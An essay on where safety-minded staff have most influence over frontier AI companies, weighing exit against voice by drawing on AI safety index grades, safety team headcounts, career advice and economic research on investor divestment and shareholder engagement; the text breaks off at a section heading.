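# Engagement or exit: where safety-minded staff have most influence over AI companies

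## What safety-minded staff are choosing between

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies also employ safety staff, who work to reduce severe harm from AI. Some study whether a model does what its developers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, or write the rules for when a company may release them. People often take these jobs because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. People with that worry can find it hard to decide whether to work for a frontier company at all, which one to join, and when to leave.

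A researcher who wants AI companies to behave more safely might have three job offers. The first is from a leader, a company whose safety practice is stronger than its peers', with a large safety team and strong models to study. The second is from a laggard, a company whose safety practice is markedly weaker than its peers', where the researcher might be the fourth person working on safety. The third, at a lower salary, is from an independent institute that tests other organisations' models and builds none. A former colleague with the same goal has spent three years at one of the companies, has watched it abandon a safety promise, and is wondering whether to resign. The researcher needs to know where one more person makes the most difference, and the colleague needs to know whether leaving would achieve more than staying and arguing.

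### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for the choice facing safety-minded staff come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. Some leave, which Hirschman called exit, as when a customer finds the local bakery's bread going stale and starts buying it elsewhere. Others complain and try to change things, which he called voice, as when a parent unhappy with the maths teaching keeps the child at the school and goes to see the head teacher. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. A loyal football supporter renews the season ticket every summer even though the club is losing, and may also complain to the board.

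For an employee, exit means leaving the company in response to its conduct, so leaving for better pay does not count. Voice ranges from objecting in a meeting to signing an open letter while still employed. Investors have the same two options, but they call exit "divestment" (selling a company's securities or refusing to hold them) and voice "engagement" (letters, meetings, votes and shareholder resolutions).

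Exit and voice affect each other. Hirschman thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave. But he also noticed that the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to go. A school may decline with very little criticism once its most demanding parents have moved their children elsewhere. The colleague has reason to worry about an AI company losing its critics this way, since the employees who resign over safety are ones who cared about it.

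### Two meanings of "leading"

When people in the field call an AI company "leading", they can mean that its models are the most capable or that its safety practice is the strongest. Advice to work at a leading company means little until it is clear which is meant. Here, "leader" and "laggard" always refer to safety practice.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent comparison of safety practice. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on the American school scale, from A (4 points) to F (0), using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The table gives the overall result and the grades in two of those areas. Existential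 safety is a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and accountability covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers, which is relevant to anyone planning to use voice.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B |
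| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute picked these companies largely for their capability, based on April 2026 rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered continued investment and regional spread. Most of the companies are therefore at or near the front in capability, but their safety grades range from C+ to F. The gap between capability and safety is clearest at xAI. The institute already had four other American companies, so it did not need xAI for regional balance. xAI qualified as a frontier developer, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

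A researcher who joins Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, also joins one of the companies advancing capabilities fastest. In the first half of 2026, its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. No company on the list has strong safety practices and is also well behind the frontier.

A company can also lead its peers with a grade as mediocre as a C+. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

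Some of the institute's recommendations address limits on what an employee's objection could achieve. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

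For a job-seeker, the broad split between the top three and the bottom three companies looks solid, but the exact order in the middle does not deserve much weight. The institute relied on public documents and a questionnaire, and it could not check what the companies told it. It set no fixed weights within each area, so each expert decided what counted most. It also concedes that safety culture, which matters to anyone choosing a workplace, is hard to observe from outside and that its method may undervalue it. The rankings also shifted in about seven months, less time than most people stay in a job. Some of that movement may reflect changes in disclosure more than changes in practice, because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it returned no answers, while Meta, which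 had not answered for the previous edition, answered this time and rose from sixth to fourth. Changes in disclosure cannot account for a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic's 2.66 and xAI's 0.65.

### How many people do this work

The number of safety staff matters to the researcher because the fourth member of a team and the two-hundredth are unlikely to make the same difference. Good figures are scarce, and the most widely circulated ones come from Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column of 18 March. Olson called the count "a rough estimate" and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about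 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

Mentat also gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but it attributes the xAI figure only to unnamed reports, so these two numbers may not be Olson's. If all the figures do come from one count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have roughly 170 between them. The summary doesn't define "safety", which could cover alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy work. A person could reasonably think that only some of these jobs bear on the risk of catastrophe.

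The count depends heavily on the definition. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts only technical safety researchers in full-time equivalents, lists 15 at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 620 in the whole field, including universities and non-profits. Its OpenAI figure is less than a tenth of the one in Mentat's summary. Growth between 2025 and 2026 might explain part of the difference, but surely not most of it.

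The companies could settle the matter but have chosen not to. In an April 2026 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many technical staff were on its safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no number. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+" for a single safety centre that works on the immediate safety of its products. For the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai had said 20 to 30 across three teams, so the two answers do not show whether its safety staff shrank.

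Given these problems, the figures support only an order-of-magnitude estimate. OpenAI has a couple of hundred safety staff on a generous definition and may have a few dozen or fewer on a strict one. xAI has almost none on any definition, and the headcount and the institute's finding agree on this. The 3.4% figure is less reliable and may already be out of date, because Mentat notes a report from the same week as the column that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total headcount during 2026.

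### The standing career advice

For people in the researcher's position, the full recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published the review in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024. Announcing the new version, 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) said that events in the intervening year had made them more concerned about working for these companies. They also wanted to explain why they still thought it made sense for some people.

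80,000 Hours bases its advice mostly on the role. It thinks that technical safety research, some governance work, the design of release policies and information security can be among the best jobs anywhere for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Staff inside a company have stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with the people whose conduct they hope to change. 80,000 Hours believes these roles can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. Most other jobs, from training larger models to sales and fundraising, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they have a great deal of trust in the company's leadership and structure.

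A laggard with three safety staff could be a fine place to do safety work if that work helps whatever the company is like, and 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. But it also offers the rule of thumb that people are much better off at a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams to address them. The review doesn't compare a leader with a laggard for a safety researcher who has offers from both.

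It is discouraging about voice. It accepts that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience" and act on it through internal complaints, whistleblowing or resignation, but it adds that in many cases these probably make no difference or could backfire. It says that a wish to influence the company's culture should be a bonus, not a main reason for taking the job. It also advises readers to keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit.

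The independent options 80,000 Hours points to include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which develop tests for dangerous abilities in models. Working at these organisations carries less risk of doing harm than working at an AI company, but they don't control the technology as a company does, and the government bodies pay less.

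The review rests on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts and on the organisation's own reasoning, so it is informed opinion, and it says that many of the considerations remain highly debated. Its comparison of companies, mostly from 2024, is also dated. It singles out Meta, then among the four most capable developers, for not having expressed concern about catastrophic risk or created policies to reduce it. By July 2026 Meta had published a safety framework and stood fourth in the index. The review also discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

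### Why investors come into it

Neither the index nor the career advice measures what happens to a company after an employee joins, complains or resigns. These effects are hard to measure because public resignations over AI safety are few, they tend to come when journalists, competitors and regulators are also pressing the company, and nobody can observe how the same company would have acted if the employee had stayed. Investors who object to a company's conduct face much the same choice between leaving and arguing, and there is far better data on what follows. Thousands of companies have listed shares, with public prices and counted votes, so economists can compare companies whose shares investors sold, or whose managers they lobbied, with similar companies they left alone, and estimate the difference. The parallel is imperfect because a good researcher may take months to replace, while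 a share can be resold within seconds. But the investor studies give some idea of how large an effect to expect from exit and from voice, which can't be learned from the employee cases alone.

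## When withdrawing money changes a company

When investors sell a company's shares in protest, the company doesn't lose any money, because it received its cash when it first issued the shares. If a pension fund sells $10 million of shares in an oil company, another investor pays the fund $10 million, and the oil company has as much cash as before.

A sale can still affect the company indirectly, for example if the new owners push it to behave better. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen thought this unlikely in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), because people who sell their shares out of concern for society probably care more about it than the buyers do. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk added that a substantial shareholder most likely has a presence on the board, and gives it up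 by selling.

Withdrawing money can also change a company by increasing its cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money. Sellers have to accept a lower price to attract buyers. Anyone who pays less for a share earns a higher return on the same future profits, so the next time the company wants money, it has to offer new investors that higher return too. Managers compare each project's expected return with the cost of capital, so when that cost goes up, some projects are no longer worth funding and the company grows more slowly than it would have.

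Suppose a project costs $100 million today and will bring in $108 million a year from now. If investors require a 7% return, they want $107 million back, and the project is worth doing. If they require 9%, they want $109 million, and the company should drop it. Divestment can change the company's plans in this way only if it raises the required return, or cost of capital, enough to make the company drop projects it would otherwise fund.

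### How far share sales move the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated the rise with a standard model of the stock market, in which every investor weighs expected return against risk. They compared a market where all investors are alike with one where some refuse to hold the shares of "dirty" companies, meaning those that impose social or environmental costs. Refusal widens the gap between the cost of capital of dirty companies and that of clean ones. Berk and van Binsbergen approximate the extra gap as:

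Extra gap ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors have historically earned for holding shares instead of safe assets. Berk and van Binsbergen set it at 6%. The rest of the formula depends on three inputs:

- V is the fraction of the stock market's value that lies in dirty companies. The larger it is, the more unwanted shares the remaining investors have to hold.
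- γ (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold dirty shares. Dividing it by 1 − γ compares the wealth of those who left with the wealth of those who remain to buy.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. At a correlation of 1 the two always move together, an investor can swap one for the other at no extra risk, and the effect is zero.

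For their baseline, Berk and van Binsbergen treated companies in the FTSE4Good US index, a list of shares that pass social and environmental screens, as clean and the other companies in the broader FTSE US index as dirty. This made V 27%. The correlation between the two groups over five years was 0.93. For γ they used 2%, the share of mutual fund money in funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance grounds. The result is 6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²), or 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company whose capital cost 7% would now pay about 7.0044%, which would lower the value today of the $100 million project by roughly $4,000.

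The effect stays small under other plausible inputs. Industry groups that promote this kind of investing put γ as high as 33%, which gives 10.6 basis points. If only the shares that no socially conscious mutual fund holds count as dirty, the formula gives 0.79 basis points. At today's levels, one more investor who sells adds almost nothing, but the effect grows steeply as more sell, because each departure leaves fewer investors to absorb the unwanted shares. If investors with half of all wealth refused to hold dirty shares, the effect would be about 22 basis points, and at 80% it would be nearly 90. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that socially responsible investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

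Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in real prices. Vanguard runs the world's largest social index fund, which tracks the FTSE4Good US index, so companies gain some socially conscious buyers when they join the index and lose them when they leave. Using records from 2002 to 2021, they found that joining the index raised a share's price by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. Even if the rise is real, it is a one-off gain that, spread over 30 years of returns, for example, would come to less than one basis point a year.

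The price test is fairly weak evidence on its own. Its estimates of long-run returns were so imprecise that the difference between clean and dirty companies was not consistently positive or negative, and a test that noisy could miss a modest effect. The argument depends more on the formula, which assumes a simplified market with a single period and investors who can move freely between shares. The formula's 2% figure comes from mutual funds alone, and it applies only to trading in listed shares. Berk and van Binsbergen didn't measure whether a divestment campaign embarrasses managers, puts off recruits or prompts a government to act.

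Economists still disagree about whether divestment moves share prices, but research suggesting that it doesn't has been influential. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), on investors who shift part of their money from more harmful companies to less harmful ones, cites this research as a reason to doubt that such investors can do much by changing companies' cost of capital.

### The boycott of South Africa

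People who favour divestment often cite the campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule. Shareholders and legislators pressed companies to leave the country, and many did. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, called it the most important boycott of its kind up to then. They found that announcements of new pressure from legislators or shareholders, and of companies pulling out, had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

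They attributed this to how little business the companies had in South Africa. A multinational that earns a tiny part of its profit in one country loses little by leaving, and investors have little reason to mark down its shares if it stays. There was also weak evidence that institutions such as pension funds held more of a company's shares after it withdrew, so a company may have gained some shareholders by giving in.

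Teoh, Welch and Wazzan measured the financial effect of the boycott, which is only part of what the campaigners wanted. A boycott could isolate a government or change public opinion abroad without affecting share prices. Their study can't show whether the campaign helped to end apartheid, but it is evidence against the more specific claim that the campaign worked by making companies poorer.

### Banks that stopped lending to coal

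When a bank refuses a company a new loan, the company loses cash it would otherwise have had. *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies* (Green and Vallee, 2025) found large effects when banks around the world began to refuse loans to the coal industry.

Coal companies were unusually exposed to a loss of bank funding. Mines and power stations are expensive to build, and their owners rely heavily on debt that banks either lend themselves or arrange by selling bonds to investors. In the January 2024 draft of their study, Green and Vallee identified 82 banks that had published coal policies between 2014 and 2021. Banks with such policies had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt financing. The draft opens with remarks by the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, who described the company's banking relationships as strong in 2020. By 2023 the same executive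 said it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

Some of these policies restricted very little, so Green and Vallee measured how strong each one was. They listed the kinds of financing a coal company might ask for, such as a loan to an existing customer to expand a power station, and calculated the fraction that each bank's policy ruled out in a given year. Scores run from 0, for a bank that refused nothing on the list, to 1, for a bank that refused everything. MUFG, a Japanese bank, scored 0.14. It declined to fund new coal power stations and mines that blast away mountaintops, but little else. Barclays scored 0.93. It stopped funding new and expanded mines and power stations, and set a schedule for ending all funding to coal companies. The last stage, in 2030, covers companies that earn more than a tenth of their revenue from coal.

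Separating the effect of the banks' decisions from the decline of coal was harder. A bank might give up coal because its coal customers were already borrowing less. Green and Vallee therefore first compared what different banks lent to the same company in the same year. If the company just wanted less debt, its borrowing should have fallen equally at all its banks, but it fell more at the banks with strict policies.

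That comparison can't show whether the company ended up short of money, because it might have borrowed the difference elsewhere. To find out, Green and Vallee used what economists call a shift-share design. They calculated each company's exposure to the new policies by taking each bank's share of the company's financing before the policies spread, multiplying it by the strength of that bank's policy, and adding up the results. A company that used to get half its financing from Barclays and half from a bank with no policy would have an exposure of about 0.47 once the Barclays policy reached full strength. With MUFG in place of Barclays, the figure would be 0.07. Green and Vallee then compared companies of similar size in the same country and year, which largely removes the influence of national regulation and local energy prices.

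More exposed companies raised less debt. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, a typical difference between companies, went with a drop of about 15% in the September 2024 version of the results and about 20% in the January draft. The companies did not make up the loss by borrowing from banks without coal policies or by issuing shares. The September results show a small but only marginally significant rise in borrowing from non-bank lenders.

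The policies also seem to have led owners to close coal power stations. After 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement, the same difference in exposure made an owner 41% more likely to close a given coal power station in a given year. Before 2015, exposure to these banks did not predict closures. In their published article, Green and Vallee estimate the total reduction in greenhouse gas emissions at 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent. At the rate they use for a petrol car, that is roughly the lifetime emissions of 12 million cars.

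The shift-share design could mislead if, within a country, coal companies already heading for trouble happened to borrow from the banks that later adopted strict policies. Green and Vallee checked the companies' earlier borrowing for this and found nothing that would explain their results. But five banks account for 88% of the weight in the estimate, so something unusual about the customers of a few banks could still distort it considerably. It is also unclear how reduced lending led to the closures, because the closures were of power stations, while the fall in borrowing was concentrated among mining companies and was too small to distinguish from zero for power companies. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies could still raise money to move away from coal, which many of the policies allowed. If so, the banks influenced these companies at least as much by steering them away from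 coal as by cutting their funding.

The total for emissions is less certain than the effect on individual companies, because it comes from a projection of how long power stations would have run without the policies. The study also doesn't show that banks are ending coal. Its data stop in 2021, and it compares more exposed companies with less exposed ones in an industry that is still operating. According to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025), a count by the campaign group Urgewald and 23 partner organisations found that commercial banks had channelled more than $385 billion to coal companies in three years, and that the flow was rising again. That doesn't contradict Green and Vallee, since lending might have been higher still without the policies, but it shows how much money remained available.

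### When exit bites

Berk and van Binsbergen think that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely achieves much, because plenty of other investors will step in. Green and Vallee found a case where other investors mostly didn't step in. The two results are compatible because the effect of withdrawing money depends on how easily the company can replace what the investor supplied. Shares in a listed company are interchangeable, and a slight discount is enough to attract a buyer. But a bank that has lent to a mining company for years knows its accounts, managers and mines, which a new lender would have to learn about before it could lend safely.

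CONSOL Energy, an American coal company, had a $400 million credit line from 14 lenders when the line came up for renewal. Green and Vallee show that nine of them, including JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America, dropped out, withdrawing about $280 million. Four of the remaining lenders increased their share and five new ones joined, most of them smaller banks. Together they added about $140 million, and the line shrank to $260 million. CONSOL had replaced half of what it lost, so each dollar a bank withdrew reduced its credit by about 50 cents, whereas a shareholder selling a dollar of stock costs a company close to nothing.

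The effect of withdrawing money also depends on how many others withdraw. Under Operation Choke Point, the US Department of Justice pressed some banks to drop certain kinds of customer. According to research that Green and Vallee cite, those customers replaced all the lost credit because the campaign reached only a small set of banks. These were also bank loans, so a close relationship with a lender is not enough to make withdrawal costly if most other lenders are still willing to lend. Green and Vallee suggest that exit from bank lending could work even when a fairly small share of lenders leave, but their evidence can't confirm this because the banks with coal policies had supplied more than half of the industry's debt.

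Lenders that promise to withdraw money also have to do it. Other researchers studied banks' earlier policies against mountaintop mining and found no drop in lending to the companies concerned, and so no effect on those companies. The coal policies that Green and Vallee studied were mostly specific enough for an outsider to check.

Finally, the company has to need what it is losing. South African business was too small a part of most multinationals for pressure over it to affect their value, and a company that can pay for its projects out of profits can ignore its banks. Even a rise in the cost of capital affects some companies more than others. Hartzmark and Shue found that it changes the emissions of heavy polluters much more than those of clean companies.

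Coal was a favourable case on all these points, and Green and Vallee chose it partly because they reasoned that if divestment has effects anywhere, they should appear there. Their figures are therefore closer to the maximum effect of exit than to its usual effect. When a researcher resigns, the employer has to look for a replacement, much as the coal company had to look for a new bank. How much the resignation hurts the company depends on how hard it is to find that replacement.

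## What shareholder engagement achieves

Instead of selling their shares, investors can keep them and engage with the company. Economists have a theory of when engagement should achieve more than selling, but the records they have studied of thousands of attempts are less encouraging than the theory.

### Why a vote can do more than a sale

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model. Each company is either dirty or clean. A dirty company causes harm worth h, spread over so many people that nobody notices their share. Becoming clean costs the company d, so society gains from the change whenever h is greater than d. Each investor owns small pieces of many companies and puts a weight of λ (lambda) on other people's welfare. A selfish investor has a λ of 0, and one with a λ of 0.01 would give up a cent to bring strangers a dollar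 of benefit.

Shareholders in the model get a binding vote on whether their company should become clean, and they vote as though their own vote will decide the matter. Someone who owns a fraction s of the company votes for the clean option if:

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

The right-hand side is what the change costs this shareholder. The bracket on the left is the gain to everyone else, which is the harm avoided minus the other shareholders' costs, and λ is the weight this shareholder gives that gain. As s shrinks towards zero, so does the personal cost, so anyone with a λ even slightly above zero votes for the change if h is greater than d, which is the best outcome for society.

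Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders, and a filter costing $1 million would prevent $5 million of harm. Each shareholder would lose $1,000. 400 of them are selfish, and the other 600 have a λ of 0.001, so they value a dollar for a stranger at a tenth of a cent. The filter would bring other people a net gain of about $4 million, which each of the 600 values at about $4,000. That exceeds their $1,000 loss, so they vote yes and the company buys the filter. All 1,000 pay for it, including the 400 who voted no. Broccardo and colleagues compare this to a tax, because nobody can leave the cost to somebody else.

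Divesting means giving up the higher returns of dirty companies, and each investor can leave that cost to others. Selfish investors also buy much of the stock that divesters sell. In the model, nobody divests unless some investors' concern (λ) is at least three-quarters of d/h. If every company faced the same choice about a filter, that threshold would be 0.15, or 150 times the concern that was enough to win the vote. Divestment would make every company clean only if every investor cared at least that much.

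Voting does nothing, however, if most shareholders are selfish. If 600 of 1,000 shareholders are selfish, the vote for the filter fails, however strongly the other 400 feel. But if those 400 care enough to bear the cost of selling, they can lower the share prices of dirty companies and lead some to clean up. Exit therefore does better than voice when most investors are selfish, although it still leaves some companies dirty and can push others into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

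A large owner may also vote against a change that small owners would support, because it would bear more of the cost. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 let a toxic substance called PFOA pollute the Ohio River instead of incinerating it. Estimates based on court documents put the cost of incineration at $19 million and the harm from pollution at $350 million. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have paid $3.8 million of that cost, whereas an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have paid about 19 cents. Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

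The model makes voting look easier than it is. Somebody has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot, and most proposals fail. Among environmental and social proposals, 3% won a majority in 2016 and 20% did in 2021. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales note in *Exit vs. Voice*, a shorter summary of their argument, that engagement may be impossible where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook (now Meta). The model also assumes that people's values are fixed. Broccardo and colleagues think exit is better at changing those values, because a boycott or divestment campaign makes news each time a famous person or institution joins it, while a shareholder vote makes news twice at most.

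### How often companies agree

Much engagement takes place in private and never reaches a vote. In *Active Ownership*, Karakaş summarises a 2015 study, written with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li, of one large asset manager's attempts to change 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The asset manager made 2,152 attempts, many of which involved several approaches to the same company. 18% of the attempts succeeded, after about a year and a half on average.

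The success rate was 24% for corporate governance issues, such as executive pay and the make-up of the board, and 13% for environmental and social issues. The 13% is probably the better guide for AI safety, because a safer AI model, like a cleaner factory, mostly benefits people outside the company.

Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect, the capacity to make the change and plenty of room to improve. Reputation and capacity mattered more for environmental and social requests, and Karakaş suggests this is because those changes are costly. The asset manager also did better at companies where it had succeeded before, and when other investors or outside groups joined in.

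In the year after the asset manager first approached them, the targeted companies' shares returned 2.3% more than expected for companies of their size. The extra return was 7.1% where the asset manager succeeded, and there was no detectable effect where it failed. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's account of the study, the researchers warned that an investor with fewer resources would probably not match these returns, because this asset manager was skilled at engagement.

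The researchers calculated the success rates from the asset manager's own records. An early draft of *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) explains that the asset manager recorded a "milestone" when a company improved its practices. A milestone shows that a change followed the asset manager's request, but somebody else may have caused it. One technology company adopted a recycling plan after three approaches from the asset manager, but Greenpeace had publicly demanded greener conduct before the first approach. Yahoo!, another recorded success, made new commitments on human rights after media attention to its conduct in China.

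Success rates also differ greatly between sets of records. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) reports an average of 52.7% across 1,077 engagements by groups of investors working through the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network founded with United Nations support. The investors, the companies, the requests and the people recording the successes were all different, so the higher rate doesn't mean that engagement became three times as effective.

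In the 2026 study, having a lead investor raised a group's success rate by 23% to 31%. The network decided which projects would have leaders, so the difference is probably not just due to keen investors volunteering to lead the easiest cases. Without a leader, each member of a group can leave the work to the others. Leading took time, though, and investors already leading other projects were less likely to take on another.

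### Companies that were about to change anyway

An investor's success rate can be high even if the investor has no influence, because of what economists call selection bias. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies will adopt a climate target next year whatever investors do. An investor who is good at spotting them approaches 20 companies, 12 of which are in that group. The investor will record a 60% success rate, although all 12 would have adopted a target anyway.

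Researchers could avoid selection bias by choosing the companies at random, as in one field experiment with an index provider. Usually, though, they have to look for a case where investors chose companies for reasons unrelated to how willing the companies were to change.

Climate Action 100+, the world's largest investor coalition on climate change, began in December 2017. It set out to engage the 100 largest emitters in a 2015 database, whether or not they seemed open to persuasion. Chance also affected which companies made the list, because estimates of emissions were so uncertain. Only 46 of the coalition's companies ranked among the top 100 emitters in a rival database. In June 2018 the coalition added 61 more companies, including Walmart and BMW. This time the investors used their own judgement and published no clear criterion.

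*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compared both groups with other large polluters in the same industries, before and after the coalition began its work. The coalition had no significant effect on how much of their annual reports companies devoted to climate change, or on their emissions per unit of output (such as a tonne of steel) in data up to 2022.

The coalition did seem to affect companies' long-term emissions targets. Its companies tightened their targets for 2035 and 2050 more than the comparison companies did, but not their targets for 2025. The difference came mainly from the 61 companies that investors had picked themselves. The table shows the difference for each group in standard deviations.

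| Target year | First 100 companies | 61 companies added later |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.61 |
| 2050 | 0.42 (marginally significant) | 1.16 |

The investors may have picked companies that were already likely to set ambitious targets. Some investors Hastreiter interviewed described choosing responsive companies as part of the "art of engagement". That makes sense for investors with limited time, but it makes their influence hard to measure. Company size might also explain the gap, since the 61 were smaller on average, with about half the emissions of the first group, and smaller companies may be easier to influence. The results for the first 100 are therefore the better guide to what the coalition achieved, and they show little effect.

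The coalition members' combined stake in the average target company rose from 4% in 2017 to 19.5% in 2023, partly because several very large American asset managers joined in 2020. But Hastreiter found no consistent sign that companies changed more when members owned more of their shares. This is some evidence against the idea that investors gain influence mainly by combining their holdings.

Hastreiter's study could have missed some effects. The coalition didn't explicitly ask for emissions cuts until 2023, after the study's emissions data end. It may also have influenced the comparison companies, which would hide part of its effect. Hastreiter discloses working for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition.

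Even where engagement did lead to stricter targets, a target for 2050 requires little of managers today, and Hastreiter doubts that distant targets are credible without nearer milestones. Some AI companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, so an employee who wins a promise about future models should be cautious about counting it as a success.

Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible also seem better at choosing responsible companies than at changing how companies behave. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) found that such funds hold companies that pollute less and have safer workplaces and more satisfied employees. Of the 134 funds whose documents the researchers read, 108 claimed to engage with companies to improve their conduct.

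To test that claim, Heath and colleagues needed cases where these funds bought more of a company's shares for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. They used ratings from Morningstar, a research company that gives funds one to five stars based on past returns and risk. Two funds with almost identical records can receive different ratings if they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. The researchers paired responsible funds with similar ordinary funds that had one star fewer. Investors put more money into the higher-rated funds, which ended up with about 23% more assets than their pairs. The responsible funds generally spread the new money across companies they already held.

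Those companies did not behave measurably better as a result. Heath and colleagues looked at 18 measures, including pollution, workplace injuries, staff satisfaction and board diversity, and found no significant effect on any after correcting for the number of tests. Results on the main measures were much the same whether or not the funds claimed to engage. More ownership by responsible funds didn't lead to more shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues either, so the funds were making little use of the method that Broccardo and colleagues recommend.

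The funds in this study together held only 0.27% of the average company. Even if they had all grown by 23%, that stake would have risen to only about 0.33%. A large investor that worked hard at engagement might still have an effect, but the study is good evidence against assuming that a company will improve just because more of its owners say they care.

### Shareholders vote, employees don't

The theoretical case for voice depends on shareholders being able to vote. Broccardo and colleagues mention in a footnote that workers can complain, but they leave complaints out of their model. In the filter example, 600 people who cared very little could bind the company and make everyone share the cost. Employees at an AI company usually can't do this, so executives could release a model even if most of the staff opposed it.

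An employee who objects may also bear most of the consequences personally, such as a lost promotion or a damaged relationship with a manager, which makes them more like an investor who divests than one who votes. Employees paid partly in company shares may have a further reason to hold back if those shares make up much of their wealth, because they, like the Bronfman family, would bear a noticeable part of the cost of a safer decision. Broccardo and colleagues make a similar point about managers with stock options.

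Private engagement is closer to what employees do, since it consists mostly of conversations with managers. An employee who knows the company's models and decision-makers may also be better informed than any outside investor. But investors whose private requests fail can seek a public shareholder vote. Employees don't have that option, and their main alternatives are to make their complaint public or leave.

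Broccardo and colleagues treat workers' refusal to work for harmful companies as a form of exit. They think such a boycott is more likely to succeed than one by customers, particularly when the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. If one employer dominates the market for a type of worker, a large enough group of those workers could make it change without being worse off themselves. AI researchers are closer to the model's competitive labour market, because several companies compete to hire them. In that market, selfish workers take the jobs that others refuse, and harmful companies have to pay more to fill them.

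## Why a threat to leave works only if it is conditional

Employees can't overrule their managers, but they can promise to stay if the company grants a demand and threaten to leave if it refuses. This conditional exit works only if managers believe both the promise and the threat. Managers can ignore the threat if they expect the employee to stay anyway, and they won't grant a demand to keep someone they expect to leave anyway.

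### How the possibility of exit affects voice

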